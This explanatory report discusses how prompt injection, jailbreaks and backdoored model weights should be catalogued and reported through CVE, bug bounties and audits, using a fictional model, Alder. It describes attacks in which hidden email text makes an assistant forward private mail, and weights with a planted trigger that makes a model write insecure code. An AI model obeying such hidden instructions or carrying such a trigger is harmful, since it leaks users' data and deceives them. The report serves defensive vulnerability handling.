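The CNA whose remit fits best, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to issue the identifier, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal. A company therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue merely by denying it. If a supplier declares that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree.

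The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute over a reported issue that the vendor did not regard as a vulnerability. Another CVE Numbering Authority challenged the decision on behalf of the researcher who found the issue, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes also clarify that the 72 hours for assigning a CVE ID should start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. With a behaviour problem, the difficult part is determining whether it is a vulnerability, so the deadline is of little use to the person reporting it.

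A small publisher such as the company behind Alder probably would not be a CNA. An auditor could ask a research CNA for an identifier, or a CNA of last resort, which has a broader remit. Neither could refuse solely because Alder is an AI model, since the CVE Program's rules forbid basing the decision on the type of technology alone.

### The AI Working Group's guidance

The CVE rules on vulnerabilities do not mention unsafe model loading or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The CVE AI Working Group, part of the CVE Program, has been trying to fill this gap. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the group's formation to August 2024. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) that month mention a blog post meant to begin a series on which AI flaws were in scope and where people should report the others.

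The CVE Program made slow progress on guidance for AI-related reports. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January describe a document, then being prepared for the Board's review, that would guide the advice to CNAs. Two weeks later, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey on when to assign identifiers had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group was still working out how to distinguish terms such as model, system and parameters. By the summer it was writing a playbook for handling AI-related reports, and the minutes give 7 July 2025 as the target for a first draft.

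The CVE Program's Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. According to the minutes, the playbook is for organisations that release products containing AI, and it focuses on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in model deserialisation (rebuilding a model from a saved file, as pickle does). The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted more precise wording to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

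The Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. According to Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions was that prompt injection generally should not receive a CVE if it only gets past a detector, but can if it exposes data. This second-hand account comes from a company that sells security products, but it matches the published rules on imperfect detection and security impact.

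The general rules already partly settle how to treat unsafe loading. When one product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions, and those functions can be used securely, each program that uses them insecurely must get its own identifier. If there is no secure way to use them, one identifier must cover all the programs. Python's pickle module can load files through a restricted loader, so a program that opens untrusted pickle files without one would have its own vulnerability. CVE-2026-1839, in the Transformers code that resumed training without weights_only enabled, fits this pattern.

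Prompt injection is harder to settle this way, because experts disagree about whether any application can safely give a language model text from strangers. If none can, the rule, read literally, would assign one identifier to the shared cause. But when a CNA is unsure, the rule recommends a separate identifier for each vulnerable product. In practice, this has the same result as the working group's view that the problems mostly belong to applications.

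In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed roughly 2,000 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these, 1.05% of the total, were traditional software flaws in AI products. The remaining third suggests that CNAs were already accepting some reports about attacks on models without waiting for the playbook. A system of AI agents sorted the records, so the proportions are approximate.

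### The 2026 pilot for AI researchers

The CVE Program granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status in the summer of 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the pilot lets the two companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. It is not meant for cataloguing faults in the models themselves.

The number of such discoveries had become a serious burden. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by early August, which its representative Madison Ficorilli believed was an annual record for any CNA. In the first four months of the year, software maintainers had received large numbers of inaccurate AI-generated reports. The newer reports were mostly valid, but the mistaken ones had become harder to recognise.

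The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participating companies to have a person validate each finding. They must also supply reproducible evidence, check for duplicates, notify the supplier before publication, and, where feasible, propose a fix or another way to reduce the danger.

The company also must not assign an identifier if the supplier is itself a CNA. Before assigning one, it must work with any other CNA named in the product's security policy. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it may choose a CNA, and can assign the identifier itself if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.

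Under one condition that is stricter than the general rules, the company should not assign an identifier if an attack is possible only in an installation that is unsupported or matters little to real-world security. Other CNAs should assign one when they can't decide. The stricter condition is understandable, because a company that can generate thousands of findings could fill the catalogue with technically correct records that nobody needs.

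The pilot will run for six months before a formal review, and its conditions do not address whether a jailbreak or another model-behaviour problem can be a vulnerability. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities on 30 July, but the forum did not address this question either, and it reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the Program. Participants complained about ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, reports that demonstrated no security impact, and findings that ignored what the product was meant to protect against. A transcript of Alder writing malware, sent to a security team without further explanation, would probably attract the same complaints.

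### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against giving CVE identifiers to models. It sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software around the model. Others concern tampered files or poisoned training data, which NVIDIA would track through supply-chain security (checks on where a file came from and who has changed it). The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to carefully altered inputs.

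NVIDIA proposes two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA concludes that the answer to both is no in almost every case.

A malicious pickle exploits a flaw in the file format and the loader, and converting the weights to a safe format removes the danger. An attacker who copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries exploits a service that allows too many queries or reveals too much detail in its answers. Someone who gets a model to repeat private training data is using the model's normal behaviour, so the service should monitor queries, or the developer should train with a method that limits memorisation. NVIDIA blames jailbreaks on the application's failure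 to detect or limit hostile requests.

It compares these cases to SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs it as a command. The database works correctly, and the fault is in the website. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database doesn't run the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and other people's text as one sequence, and developers have no equally reliable way to keep them apart. The application can limit the damage, but some of the weakness remains in the model.

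NVIDIA's second test also understates how much models differ. It is based on the view that susceptibility to hostile prompts is a property of machine learning in general, so an identifier would only restate a known fact. But CAISI found R1-0528 far easier to jailbreak than the American models, and a customer choosing between models would want to know that. A CVE may not be the best way to inform them, since the customer could not install a patch and would have to wait for a new model, add a filter or choose a competitor.

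The stronger part of NVIDIA's argument is practical. A CVE record names a product and its affected versions, so software can check automatically whether a company has an affected version. This works for Transformers versions before 5.3.0, but it works badly for a model tendency that depends on the wording of a prompt, the surrounding filters and partly on chance.

### CERT/CC's thought experiment

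Six years before the current rules, researchers connected with CERT/CC considered the opposite approach. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues suppose that flaws in machine learning do receive CVE identifiers, then follow them through discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They consider both learning algorithms and individual trained models.

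Assigning an identifier to an algorithm would be difficult. If a common training method makes image classifiers easy to fool, the record would cover a huge number of models whose makers may have no connection to one another, with no single supplier to notify and no corrected version to recommend. CERT/CC published an advisory of roughly this kind in 2020, on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights.

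An identifier for one trained model would have a clearer owner, but the later stages would still be difficult. The analyst would have to decide how often an attack must succeed before it counts. A severity score designed for software would be a poor measure of the harm from a wrong answer, which depends on where someone uses the model. The owner could retrain the model, but that might introduce other faults or make it worse at its job.

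Spring and colleagues did see a benefit in identifiers, which could have connected academic researchers with the people who ran machine learning systems. The researchers knew a great deal about attacks on such systems but had no clear way to reach the people running them. That is a good reason for a shared catalogue of AI problems, though it doesn't have to be the CVE catalogue.

### Reporting flaws through a separate process

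Cattell and colleagues propose such a separate process for behaviour outside a model's intent and scope. A reporter does not have to show harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that gives worse medical advice to one group of patients could qualify, even if nobody has attacked it.

The process depends on developers stating what a model is for. Cattell and colleagues want them to do this in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a released model. A developer could escape most reports by writing a very narrow scope or none at all, so the proposal includes an independent panel to settle disagreements and a way to expand the scope as people find new uses for the model. Such a panel would be valuable, but someone has to fund it and persuade developers to accept its decisions.

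*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on getting reports to the right people. It recommends a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also recommends shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models.

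The person reporting would not need to classify the finding correctly before sending it. They would use the form to describe what happened, on which system and version, and with what consequences, and the recipients could then sort it. This is a considerable advantage for a user who sees a strange answer and cannot know whether it came from the weights, a poisoned template or a malicious kernel. But a central form could also attract large numbers of weak reports, which CVE staff are already struggling with, and a jailbreak sent to many companies at once is more likely to leak before any of them can respond.

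### An assistant that leaks private data

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on Alder. An attacker sends a customer a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the customer's private messages to another address. The assistant puts its instructions and the attacker's message into one prompt. Alder follows the hidden text, and the assistant's software forwards the private messages.

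Confidential data has reached an attacker, so the case passes the CVE test of security impact. A precedent is CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems in entries called issues. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes the CVE record, which applies to GitLab's software and lists the affected versions, as other CVE records do. According to the general description of this weakness, the fault lies in how a product constructs its prompts, so the model fails to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions.

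A 2026 record is an even clearer example of a fault in the application. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a tool in Amazon's Strands Agents package was supposed to get a person's consent before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could pass an option that turned off this check. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. A better model might have refused the prompt, but retraining could not have fixed the tool, which should never have let a prompt turn off its safety check.

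Under NVIDIA's approach, the email assistant would likewise get an identifier and Alder would not. Spring and colleagues' thought experiment would allow Alder its own identifier as well, which could warn other companies that had built on the model that their products probably shared the weakness. However, the record could not list a fixed version until somebody retrained Alder.

Cattell and colleagues' process would also accept the case, since forwarding mail to a stranger is clearly outside the assistant's purpose. It is less certain whether Alder itself has a flaw. If its publisher had said the model could safely handle untrusted text, obeying the hidden message would be outside the model's stated scope. If the publisher had warned against that use, the assistant's maker would be more to blame. Under Longpre and colleagues' approach, both the publisher and the assistant's maker would receive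 the report, and no one would have to settle that question first.

The CVE answer is right but incomplete. It is right because the assistant's maker can act immediately, and could require the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. But the record would probably not mention how readily Alder obeys hidden instructions, which varies greatly between models, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed. A second report should therefore go to Alder's developer.

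### Weights with a planted trigger

Suppose an attacker has altered Alder's weights so that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The file contains no commands, the loader works correctly, and the model behaves normally without the phrase. Classified by its cause, this is a model-behaviour problem, but the attacker put it there deliberately.

The CVE Program's rules don't settle whether a backdoored model counts as a vulnerability. They exclude general-purpose malicious code, but a product that someone has modified to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, may count at the CNA's discretion. Alder would fit that description well if a thief had replaced the official weights on the Hub, but not if the publisher had built the trigger into its own model from the start. The rules also exclude vulnerabilities planted for research or teaching, so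 a CNA could not assign an identifier to a backdoored model that researchers had made purely as a demonstration.

NVIDIA treats backdoors planted through poisoned training data as the one possible exception to its position. Unlike a general susceptibility to jailbreaks, such a backdoor is in a particular file, and other people can reproduce its effect. NVIDIA still thinks checking where data and files came from would often work better.

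Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* draws a different conclusion from the same gap, calling for a catalogue and identification system that would cover AI risks. It says the CVE Program has focused exclusively on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components. "Exclusively" is somewhat too strong, because the current rules allow a CVE for a product with a backdoor. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it would benefit from an AI risk catalogue, but the gap is real. A company that has downloaded poisoned weights needs to know as urgently as one with a vulnerable library.

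An identifier would be useful here because a company could compare the checksum of its copy with that of the poisoned file, and replace the weights if they matched. The identifier would be less useful once people had trained the poisoned model further or quantised it, because their versions would have different checksums and might still respond to the trigger. Someone would have to trace and test each of those versions.

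The finding would qualify under Cattell and colleagues' process, since no honest statement of a model's purpose would include a secret trigger. However, the process relies on the developer wanting to correct the flaw. If the publisher planted the trigger, the report should go to the hub, which can remove the file. Longpre and colleagues' method of sending the report to several recipients would then be safer, provided the suspected publisher did not receive it first.

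| Approach | Assistant that leaks private data | Weights with a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Program's rules | Identifier for the assistant | Identifier allowed if someone modified the product |
| NVIDIA | Identifier for the assistant, none for the model | Possible exception |
| Spring and colleagues' thought experiment | Possible second identifier for the model | Identifier for the model |
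| Cattell and colleagues | Flaw in the assistant, and perhaps in the model | Flaw in the model |
| Longpre and colleagues | One report to the makers of both | One report to the publisher, the hub and affected users |

How to classify the leaking assistant is fairly settled. The choice of scheme matters most for the planted trigger, because a CNA following the current rules could reasonably accept or reject it.

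### Bug bounties

Many findings reach a company through its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. Any large AI company sends reports of server flaws to its security team, but companies have treated jailbreaks less consistently.

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, it excluded problems with what a model writes unless the reporter could directly demonstrate a security impact on one of its services. It provided a separate form for reporting model behaviour. Google made a similar division when it introduced a bounty for AI products in October 2025. It offered rewards for attacks that stole a user's data or made a product take unauthorised actions, but asked people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback button.

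Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks. In May 2025, separately from its programme for ordinary security vulnerabilities, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests, against a filter meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft's severity guide for AI products ranks prompt injection partly by whether an attacker can reach another user's data and how much the victim has to do for the attack to work. A jailbreak that affects only the attacker's own conversation would not be rated serious by that standard.

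These policies treat the two kinds of finding differently because a security team can reproduce a data leak, close it and pay the reporter. A single jailbreak is less useful to that team, because retraining takes a long time and a slightly different prompt may still work. Anthropic's offer partly avoided this problem by asking for a method that worked across many requests.

An auditor may therefore need to report the same discovery through different channels, depending on what it can do. If hidden text makes an assistant write a rude poem, the auditor should use the feedback form. If the same text makes the assistant forward a customer's email, the auditor should report it to the security team with proof that the data left the account. Companies often revise what they will accept and pay for, so the auditor should read the current terms before testing, especially the rules on which tests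 are allowed.

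## Comparing the cases: how an auditor can separate the findings

Before deciding where to send a report, an auditor has to work out which part of the system caused the problem. The six cases had faults in very different parts, and most involved more than one.

| Case | Where the defect lay | How people found it | What it harmed or threatened | Who could fix it | What counted as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
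| Safetensors review, 2023 | The file reader and the conversion script | Reading the code and running it on random inputs | Programs that load models, and machines that convert them | Hugging Face | New checks in the reader, a warning in the script |
| Configuration flaw in Transformers, 2026 | The loader | Tracing downloaded data through the code | Users' machines | Hugging Face | Version 5.3.0 |
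| Scans of public collections | Individual files | Automated scans and inspection by hand | Machines that opened a malicious file | Publishers and hosting platforms | Removal or conversion of the file |
| Chat templates, 2024–2026 | A loader with no sandbox, or the template's own text | Scanning and comparing templates | Users' machines, or the accuracy of answers | The loader's developers, or whoever published the file | A patched loader, or the original template |
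| DeepSeek, 2025 | A database, an app and the trained weights | Network searches, app analysis and jailbreak tests | Users' data, and possible victims of harmful answers | DeepSeek, and companies that host its models | A closed database, but no agreed standard for the weights |
| Agents in security tests, 2026 | Test environments, other companies' systems and the models | Alerts, logs and transcripts | Hugging Face and three other organisations | Each system's owner, and the models' developers | Patches and tighter isolation, but no agreed standard for conduct |

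The repairs differed most in how long they took. Hugging Face released a corrected version of Transformers nine days after Pluto Security reported the configuration flaw. DeepSeek's R1 was easy to jailbreak in early 2025, and its successor, V4 Pro, was still easy to jailbreak in May 2026.

In nearly every case, the official fix also left some people exposed, including users of the hosted conversion service, old versions of Transformers and downloaded copies of R1. Auditors should therefore record what has to change on the user's own machine before a finding can be closed, rather than closing it when the supplier announces a fix.

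### The substitution test

An auditor can test a language model much as a mechanic tests a suspect part, by swapping it for a good one and seeing whether the fault goes away. The following test is a proposal based on the six cases and has no official standing.

The auditor replaces the trained weights with random numbers in arrays of the same shape and keeps the software and all other files unchanged. The model will produce nonsense, but the loader still reads the same files and goes through the same steps, so a finding that persists comes from the software.

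The auditor then restores the original weights and runs them in different, fully patched software, with the same template and settings. A finding that persists belongs to the model, unless one of the other files explains it. To check, the auditor replaces the template, configuration, tokenizer and custom code with trusted copies, one at a time. If one replacement removes the finding, the finding belongs to the file that was replaced. If the finding appears only when several parts are combined, the auditor should report it as an interaction.

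"Weights" here means the model's numerical parameters, not the file that stores them, so a command hidden in a pickle file is not part of the weights. NVIDIA also blames the file format and the framework for such attacks.

### Applying the test to three findings

The table gives the results that the known mechanisms predict.

| Change | Configuration flaw | Compliance after a jailbreak | Poisoned template |
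|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Persists | Disappears | Disappears |
| Same weights in other, patched software | Disappears | Persists | Persists |
| Trusted copy of config.json | Disappears | Persists | Persists |
| Trusted copy of the template | Persists | Persists | Disappears |
| Result | Loader | Weights | Template |

The configuration flaw persists with random weights because the loader imports the attacker's kernel regardless of their values. Installing Transformers 5.3.0 removes the flaw, but so does replacing config.json, so the test identifies two parts, and the auditor has to ask which one failed to work as intended. Hugging Face offered trust_remote_code=False as protection against code from strangers, so the loader should have handled a malicious file safely, and the vulnerability is in the loader. The altered config.json is a malicious file, which the auditor should report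 to the hub.

Compliance after a jailbreak shows the opposite pattern. A model with random weights can't produce a usable answer to any request, harmful or not, while the same model with its trained weights should comply in any program that runs it correctly. CAISI's local tests of R1-0528 support this. An auditor repeating the comparison would have to turn off any filters, because otherwise a change of software could appear to fix the model.

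If the template is poisoned, an auditor who changes only the weights and the software could wrongly blame the model. The false answers disappear with random weights, and they persist in another program because that program reads the same template. Fogel and colleagues saw similar results in four different programs. The auditor can identify the cause only by restoring the original template.

### Limits of substitution

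Testing with random weights tells the auditor a lot if a finding persists, but may tell them little if it disappears. For example, an email assistant running on random weights would never forward a private message, so the leak would stop even if the assistant had no safety check. It is better to replace the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action. If the assistant carries out the request, the check is missing regardless of which model the company uses. The same method works for vulnerabilities found by an agent, because the auditor can replay the agent's recorded requests without a model.

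An outside auditor can't swap the weights behind a hosted service, and the service may change between two tests without anyone noticing. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of such services often can't see which version they have, and that they can't reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. The auditor can still record the date and the exact requests, and ask the company to run the comparison.

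Changing the software can mislead too. Two programs may share a library with the same bug, or one may need the weights in a quantised form, which changes their values slightly. Some behaviour also varies by chance, so one different answer after a swap is weak evidence. *PACE* (2026), a paper on security controls for agents that use tools, specifies a suitable method, which is to give both versions the same cases and compare the results with an exact McNemar test. The test uses only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose an auditor tries 100 prompts with two templates, and 12 get a harmful answer only with the old template and two only with the new one. If the template made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time.

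The test also doesn't show who caused a fault. A backdoor in the weights remains when a different program loads them, as an accidental flaw does. To find out whether someone planted the fault, an auditor has to trace where the file came from.

### One demonstration or a rate

One reproducible demonstration proves a code flaw. If a harmless test file makes a loader run a command when it should not, the flaw exists, even if a hundred other files load safely. One success was also enough to prove the timing flaw in Diffusers, even though an attack needed luck to fall within a gap of about 0.3 seconds.

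One bad answer shows only that a model can give it, so most behaviour reports need to state how often the model gives such answers. Cattell and colleagues propose a process in which a developer can reject a report on statistical grounds if its examples are incomplete or unrepresentative.

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same vulnerable target 100 times. The target's SQL injection flaw was present in every run, but the models' success rates ranged from 44% for qwen2.5-coder:14b to 92% for Gemini Flash-Lite. The flaw is a vulnerability in the target, while the success rate measures the behaviour of the model and its tools. If an auditor looked for the flaw with the weakest model, and the runs were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.56^5, or about one in 18, so a few failed attacks are poor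 evidence that a system is secure.

### What 0 in 100 and 50 in 50 mean

Suppose Alder, the fictional model, complies with a harmful request with the same probability p each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no compliance in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

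After 100 refusals in a row, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would comply with about 30,000 of them. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the auditor would need 299 trials with no compliance.

The calculation also works in the other direction. Cisco found a jailbreak for all 50 of the requests it tried on R1, and the lower bound is the value of p at which 50 successes in a row would have a 5% chance:

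p^50 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94.

Cisco's result therefore supports a success rate of at least about 94% for that attack on requests of that kind.

For results between the extremes, auditors can use the Wilson interval. If s of n trials succeed and r = s/n, its limits are

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreaks, prefers this formula to the simpler normal approximation because it still works when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 50 successes in 50, the simpler formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. The Wilson interval starts at about 93%, slightly below the earlier bound because it is two-sided and uses a different method.

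### When the trials are not what they seem

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If an auditor sends ten prompts ten times each to a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the 100 records amount to only ten independent trials. If the model never complies, the upper bound on its compliance rate is about 26%, not 3%. *PACE* accounts for related results when estimating uncertainty by resampling complete episodes of an agent's work, or whole tasks when several attacks share one, instead of treating each action as separate.

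Automated jailbreak searches raise a similar problem. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an attack that adapts over several steps as one trial with a fixed budget. By that rule, Cisco ran 50 trials, no matter how many prompts its program tried for each request. The result then depends on the budget, so a report should state what the budget was.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the finding. In the experiment with four attackers, Claude Sonnet exploited nothing in 31 of its 100 runs, most of which were classed as an "API error trap". Its success rate for SQL injection was 69%, so it must have exploited that flaw in every one of the other 69 runs. If the errors came from the test set-up, the 69% mostly measures how often a run worked properly. *PACE* reports technical failures as a separate rate, and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds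 5%.

The program that judges the answers can cause larger errors than sampling. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI-driven attack testing, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The review estimates that common pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. If Alder complied in 50 of 1,000 trials, such a judge would flag 45 of those answers and 285 of the other 950. The auditor would report a compliance rate of 33% instead of the true 5%.

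A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that a judge's uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack, not on the model under test. The paper adds a margin above and below the measured rate, equal to the judge's error rate for that attack. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the margin is ten percentage points, which is too wide to support an upper bound of 3%. For a small test, reading every answer is probably the easiest solution.

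Even with a perfect judge and independent trials, an auditor learns only about prompts like those in the test. Alder could refuse a hundred ordinary requests and still comply often when a prompt contains a jailbreak or a hidden trigger.

### Why CVSS does not express a rate

No CVSS metric records how often an attack works. The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), published by FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the system. The attack complexity metric covers what an attacker must do to get around built-in protections, and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts. The attack requirements metric comes closer because it covers attacks that may need several launches before one works, but its only possible values are "none" and "present". A scorer might use these to separate an attack that usually works from one that rarely does, but success rates of 3%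 and 40% would look the same.

The main score also assumes a reasonable worst case. That makes sense for software, because someone who can run code on a machine once can usually do whatever they want there. But a company whose model gives harmful answers may care most about how often it does so. CVSS has no obvious place for the harm done by malware that Alder writes for someone. Version 4.0 can count effects on other systems and on human safety, but the scorer would have to guess what the person did with the code.

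Several organisations have looked for another measure. The bug bounty company Intigriti considers CVSS suitable for many AI security findings, but recommends a custom scale based on outcomes for harmful or misleading answers. Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, includes the success rate in its risk score. It multiplies the part of the score for attacks that people can carry out by 0.8 + 0.2 × the success rate, so a rise in the success rate from 10% to 100% increases that part by only about 22%. Promptfoo chose this formula so that a dangerous but unreliable attack would keep most of its weight. That is reasonable, but nobody could work out the success rate from the final score.

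Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings run from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

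This makes the scale useful for deciding what to fix first, but a poor measure of whether a model has improved. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. An auditor who retested a model after a year could therefore see its score fall even if its weights had not changed. The simplest solution is to report the rate beside any severity score, with the number of trials and the attack used.

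### An audit log for Alder

Suppose a customer wants to use Alder in an email assistant made by another company, and hires an auditor to check both the model and the assistant. Alder's official repository contains safetensors weights and an old pickle file, and a volunteer has published a GGUF conversion.

The auditor works on a spare machine that holds no passwords and has no outgoing internet connection. Even inspection should happen there, because a program that scans a hostile file may itself have a flaw. The auditor first copies the files onto the machine and records their checksums and exact revisions. Before loading anything, the auditor lists the pickle's instructions, reads the configuration and any Python code, and compares the templates. The auditor then loads the model in patched software and watches for unexpected files or attempts to connect to the internet. Tests of the model's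 behaviour come last, and tests of the assistant use an invented mailbox.

The auditor writes down five findings before classifying any of them:

1. The old pickle contains an instruction to run a command.
2. The customer's server has Transformers 5.2.0 and the kernels package.
3. Alder refuses 100 out of 100 direct requests for malware, but complies with 41 out of 50 after a jailbreak.
4. The volunteer's version gives false answers when a prompt contains a certain phrase.
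5. The assistant forwards private email when a message contains hidden instructions.

The second finding is what Spring and colleagues call an instance, a particular computer that uses a vulnerable product. The vulnerability already has a CVE, so the auditor doesn't need a new one. For the third finding, the Wilson interval for the jailbreak's success rate is 69% to 90%, while the 100 refusals are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% for direct requests. The fourth finding disappears when the auditor restores Alder's official template.

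The fifth case needs two entries because the leak requires both a missing check in the assistant and Alder following hidden instructions, and these two problems have different owners. To test the check, the auditor replaces Alder with a script that always asks to forward a message, and the assistant sends the message without asking the customer. To test Alder, the auditor gives it 60 messages with hidden instructions in a separate program where the forwarding tool is a harmless imitation. Alder tries to follow the instructions 18 times, a rate of 30% with an uncertainty range of 20% to 43%.

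| Entry | Owner | Severity measure | Where to report it | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious pickle | Alder's publisher | What the command would do (no CVSS score) | Hub and publisher | Check that the file is gone and scan the current revision |
| 2. Outdated Transformers | Customer | Published CVSS score, adjusted for this server | Customer's security team | Load a harmless test configuration after the upgrade |
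| 3. Malware after a jailbreak | Alder's developer | 41 in 50, with a CJS level | Developer's channel for jailbreaks | Repeat the old requests and add new ones, with the same attack budget |
| 4. Poisoned template | Volunteer | Rate of false answers with and without the phrase | Hub and volunteer | Compare the new template with the official one, then repeat the questions |
| 5a. No approval before forwarding | Assistant's maker | CVSS score | Maker's security team, with a request for a CVE | Run the script again and confirm that the assistant asks for approval |
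| 5b. Obeys hidden instructions | Alder's developer | 18 in 60 | Developer's channel for model behaviour | Test new messages with the same imitation tool |

Entries 5a and 5b should refer to each other, but the auditor can close them separately. If the assistant's maker adds the approval step, the serious leak stops and the auditor can close 5a, even though Alder still follows some hidden instructions. Anthropic's draft scale also allows for such links, since a jailbreak's level can rise if it makes another open finding materially worse. After both repairs, the auditor should repeat the original test on the complete assistant, because a customer may approve a malicious request without reading it carefully.

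For the behaviour entries, Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the examples and repeating the check periodically, even after a successful retest, because a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

### The whole-system objection

Someone could object that these entries are artificial, because the harm comes from the whole system. No email leaked because of Alder alone, and none would have leaked through the assistant if Alder had ignored the hidden text. Spring and colleagues offer good support for this view, because they include unexpected interactions between systems in their definition of a vulnerability and argue that what counts as one depends partly on the surroundings. For example, a sticker on a stop sign could not endanger anyone through an image classifier until there were self-driving cars, though the classifier's mathematics did not have to change.

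Cattell and colleagues also want developers to describe the complete system as well as the model. For example, a developer could write in the model's description that it sometimes produces hate speech, and in the product's description that a filter blocks it. A tester who looked only at the model would report a problem that the product's users might never see. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with different instructions and software also support describing the whole system.

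The objection is right about harm, and an auditor who only tested each part separately would miss some of it. The safetensors review gives an example in which no single part is faulty. Two JSON parsers can each follow the standard and still read different weights from one file with duplicate keys. Swapping either parser removes the disagreement, so the substitution test can't trace it to one of them. The sensible fix is a rule in the file format.

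But people repair systems one part at a time. The assistant's maker can add an approval step today but can't retrain Alder. Alder's developer can't patch the assistant, but has other customers who may have built products with no approval step. A single entry for the whole system would give neither of them a clear task, and either could close it after doing half the work. Spring and colleagues call a change a fix if it removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation if it only reduces the impact, as a filter in front of Alder does.

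Software vulnerability catalogues already record some flaws under a single product, even though they arise from its interaction with a language model. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities of the same kind as the GitLab flaw that exposed private issues. Each could do harm only through a language model, but the catalogue assigns them to the product because its maker can change how the product builds the prompt.

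If the entries are separate, each owner may treat the other's repair as sufficient, so the customer should name one person to follow both entries and arrange the final test of the complete assistant.
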